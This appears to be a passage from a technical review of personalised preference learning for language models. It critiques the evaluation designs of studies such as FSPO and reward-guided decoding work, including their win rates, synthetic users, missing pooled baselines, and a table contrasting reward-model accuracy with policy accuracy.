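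*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) includes a very small test of this kind. One author labelled image captions twice, once as if choosing for a picture book and once as a magazine editor, and the researchers fitted a model to each set of labels. The same author then compared captions from the two models without knowing which was which. When judging for a picture book, they preferred the picture-book model on 89 images out of 100 and the other model on five. As a magazine editor, they preferred the magazine model on 93 and the other on three. The method can therefore learn two very different tastes from one person's labels. However, the author was acting out both tastes and knew the hypothesis, so the result is weak evidence of how much real people differ.

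The user study in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses a different control, a randomly chosen response. Participants first compare pairs of responses to a query, and the system uses their answers to select a response. They then judge the system's selections from two stages of the process, and the random response, against the same baseline. This measures how much selection helps, but not whether the system has learned a participant's own preferences, because a system that learned only what most people like would also beat a random choice. Adding a response selected with another participant's answers would separate the benefit of personalisation from that of learning common preferences.

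### Few-shot preference optimisation

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger wins with real people. In its method, few-shot preference optimisation, the language model receives a person's labelled comparisons in its prompt and then answers a new question. It has no parameters for individual users. During training, the model sees some of one user's comparisons and learns to raise the probability of the response that user preferred in another comparison. In one of the paper's illustrations, someone who would rather celebrate a birthday with a quiet dinner than a rooftop party asks for a new hobby, and the model suggests photography.

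The training users were invented people. Language models wrote responses from different viewpoints and chose between them on these people's behalf. If a person's description left a choice unclear, GPT-4o picked an answer and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice again. This reduced the average entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single comparison, that is like raising the probability of the more likely answer from 66% to 97%.

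Real people answer less consistently than simulated users. A model that has learned to adapt from nearly noiseless simulated users may therefore give each real answer too much weight and shrink its estimates too little. Adding realistic noise to the synthetic labels might lead the model to give each answer less weight.

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants labelled pairs of responses and then judged answers to new questions, with 11 questions in the evaluation. They preferred the personalised response 68.2% of the time over one from the generic Llama 3.2 3B model, and 72.3% of the time over one from a model trained to imitate the varied responses in the training data. The paper's significance test treats every judgement as independent, although each person gave several. But even if each person counted as a single observation,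 68% would be about 2.6 standard errors above half, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The human study did not include a model tuned on pooled preferences. The imitation model is a poor substitute, because it learned what the responses looked like but not which ones people preferred. Singh and colleagues did include a pooled model in an experiment with synthetic users, where a language model judged the responses. It beat the generic model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the equivalent version of FSPO. That 72.4% is higher than the 68.2% FSPO achieved with people, but the judges were different, so we can't conclude that a pooled model would have done better with the human participants. Still, a pooled model can also beat a generic one, so a 68% win rate over a generic model is not by itself evidence of personalisation.

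Personal taste may matter more in this study than in *PRISM-X* because participants supplied new labels instead of relying on old ones, the questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel, and the responses used for training recommended quite different things. A preference for museums over bars is also easier to detect from a few answers than a preference for one style of writing. Singh and colleagues could test how much of the gain was personal by giving the model another participant's comparisons.

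### Accurate rewards and personalised text

Suppose a personalised reward model does predict held-out comparisons better than a pooled one. It may still fail to improve what a language model writes, as Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found for several of the models described earlier. Instead of training a language model for each person, they used the rewards to guide a shared one while it wrote, a method called reward-guided decoding. The language model π proposes its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the system picks the token v with the highest score:

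score(v) = log π(v | text so far) + λ · r(text so far, followed by v)

Here r is the person's estimated utility and λ sets its influence.

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher utility, but the score also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the language model gives "Sure" a log-probability of −0.5 and "No" one of −1.5, while the reward model gives "No" a reward 0.4 higher than "Sure". With λ = 1, the system outputs "Sure". Multiplying all rewards by five changes the output to "No" but leaves the reward model's ranking accuracy unchanged. Strong shrinkage can have a similar effect to a small λ, because it leaves the personal part of the reward too small to change many words.

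The reward model also has to score unfinished sentences, although it usually learned from complete responses. A person may like a blunt answer that ends with a joke, but its first few words are only blunt.

Rezk and colleagues measured these effects by calculating how often the combined score favours the response a person preferred, which they call policy accuracy. The table shows results for summaries, using the largest of three language models.

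| | Reward model's accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each person | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without rewards | – | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. The other reward models in the table made the language model's ranking of the responses worse than it was with no reward. Across all methods tested, the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model.

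On PRISM, the pooled reward model was more accurate than every personalised one. It correctly predicted 64.5% of held-out comparisons from people new to the model, compared with 62.7% for PReF, the best personalised model. VPL had the highest policy accuracy, which Rezk and colleagues describe as a reversal of the ranking. But they measured policy accuracy on one comparison from each of 139 people, and VPL's largest lead over the pooled model was about three comparisons.

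Policy accuracy is measured on existing responses, so Rezk and colleagues also tested what models write. Language models wrote titles for research abstracts, and the researchers counted how many words these shared with the author's own title. With a language model of three billion parameters, LoRe's reward model ranked 65.6% of titles correctly and the pooled one 85.0%, yet both led to a word-overlap score of 45.1. Without rewards the score was 44.9. Ranking accuracy can therefore matter little to what a model writes, but this is a weak test of personal taste. The rejected titles came from other papers on similar subjects, so a reward model could often rank titles correctly based on how well they matched the abstract. The nearly equal scores also suggest that the choice of reward model rarely changed the words the system wrote.

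The results looked far better when the reward models scored the text they had guided. The pooled model scored its guided text above unguided text 99.9% of the time. Searching for text with a high estimated utility also finds text whose utility the model overestimates, and scoring that text with the same model doesn't reveal the error.

Showing the language model relevant examples of an author's earlier choices worked better. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 48.9 this way, about three points above the best personalised reward model. Rezk and colleagues recommend this simpler method, but the examples also show the model what academic titles look like in general. Testing it with another author's examples would show how much of the improvement came from matching the author's own preferences.
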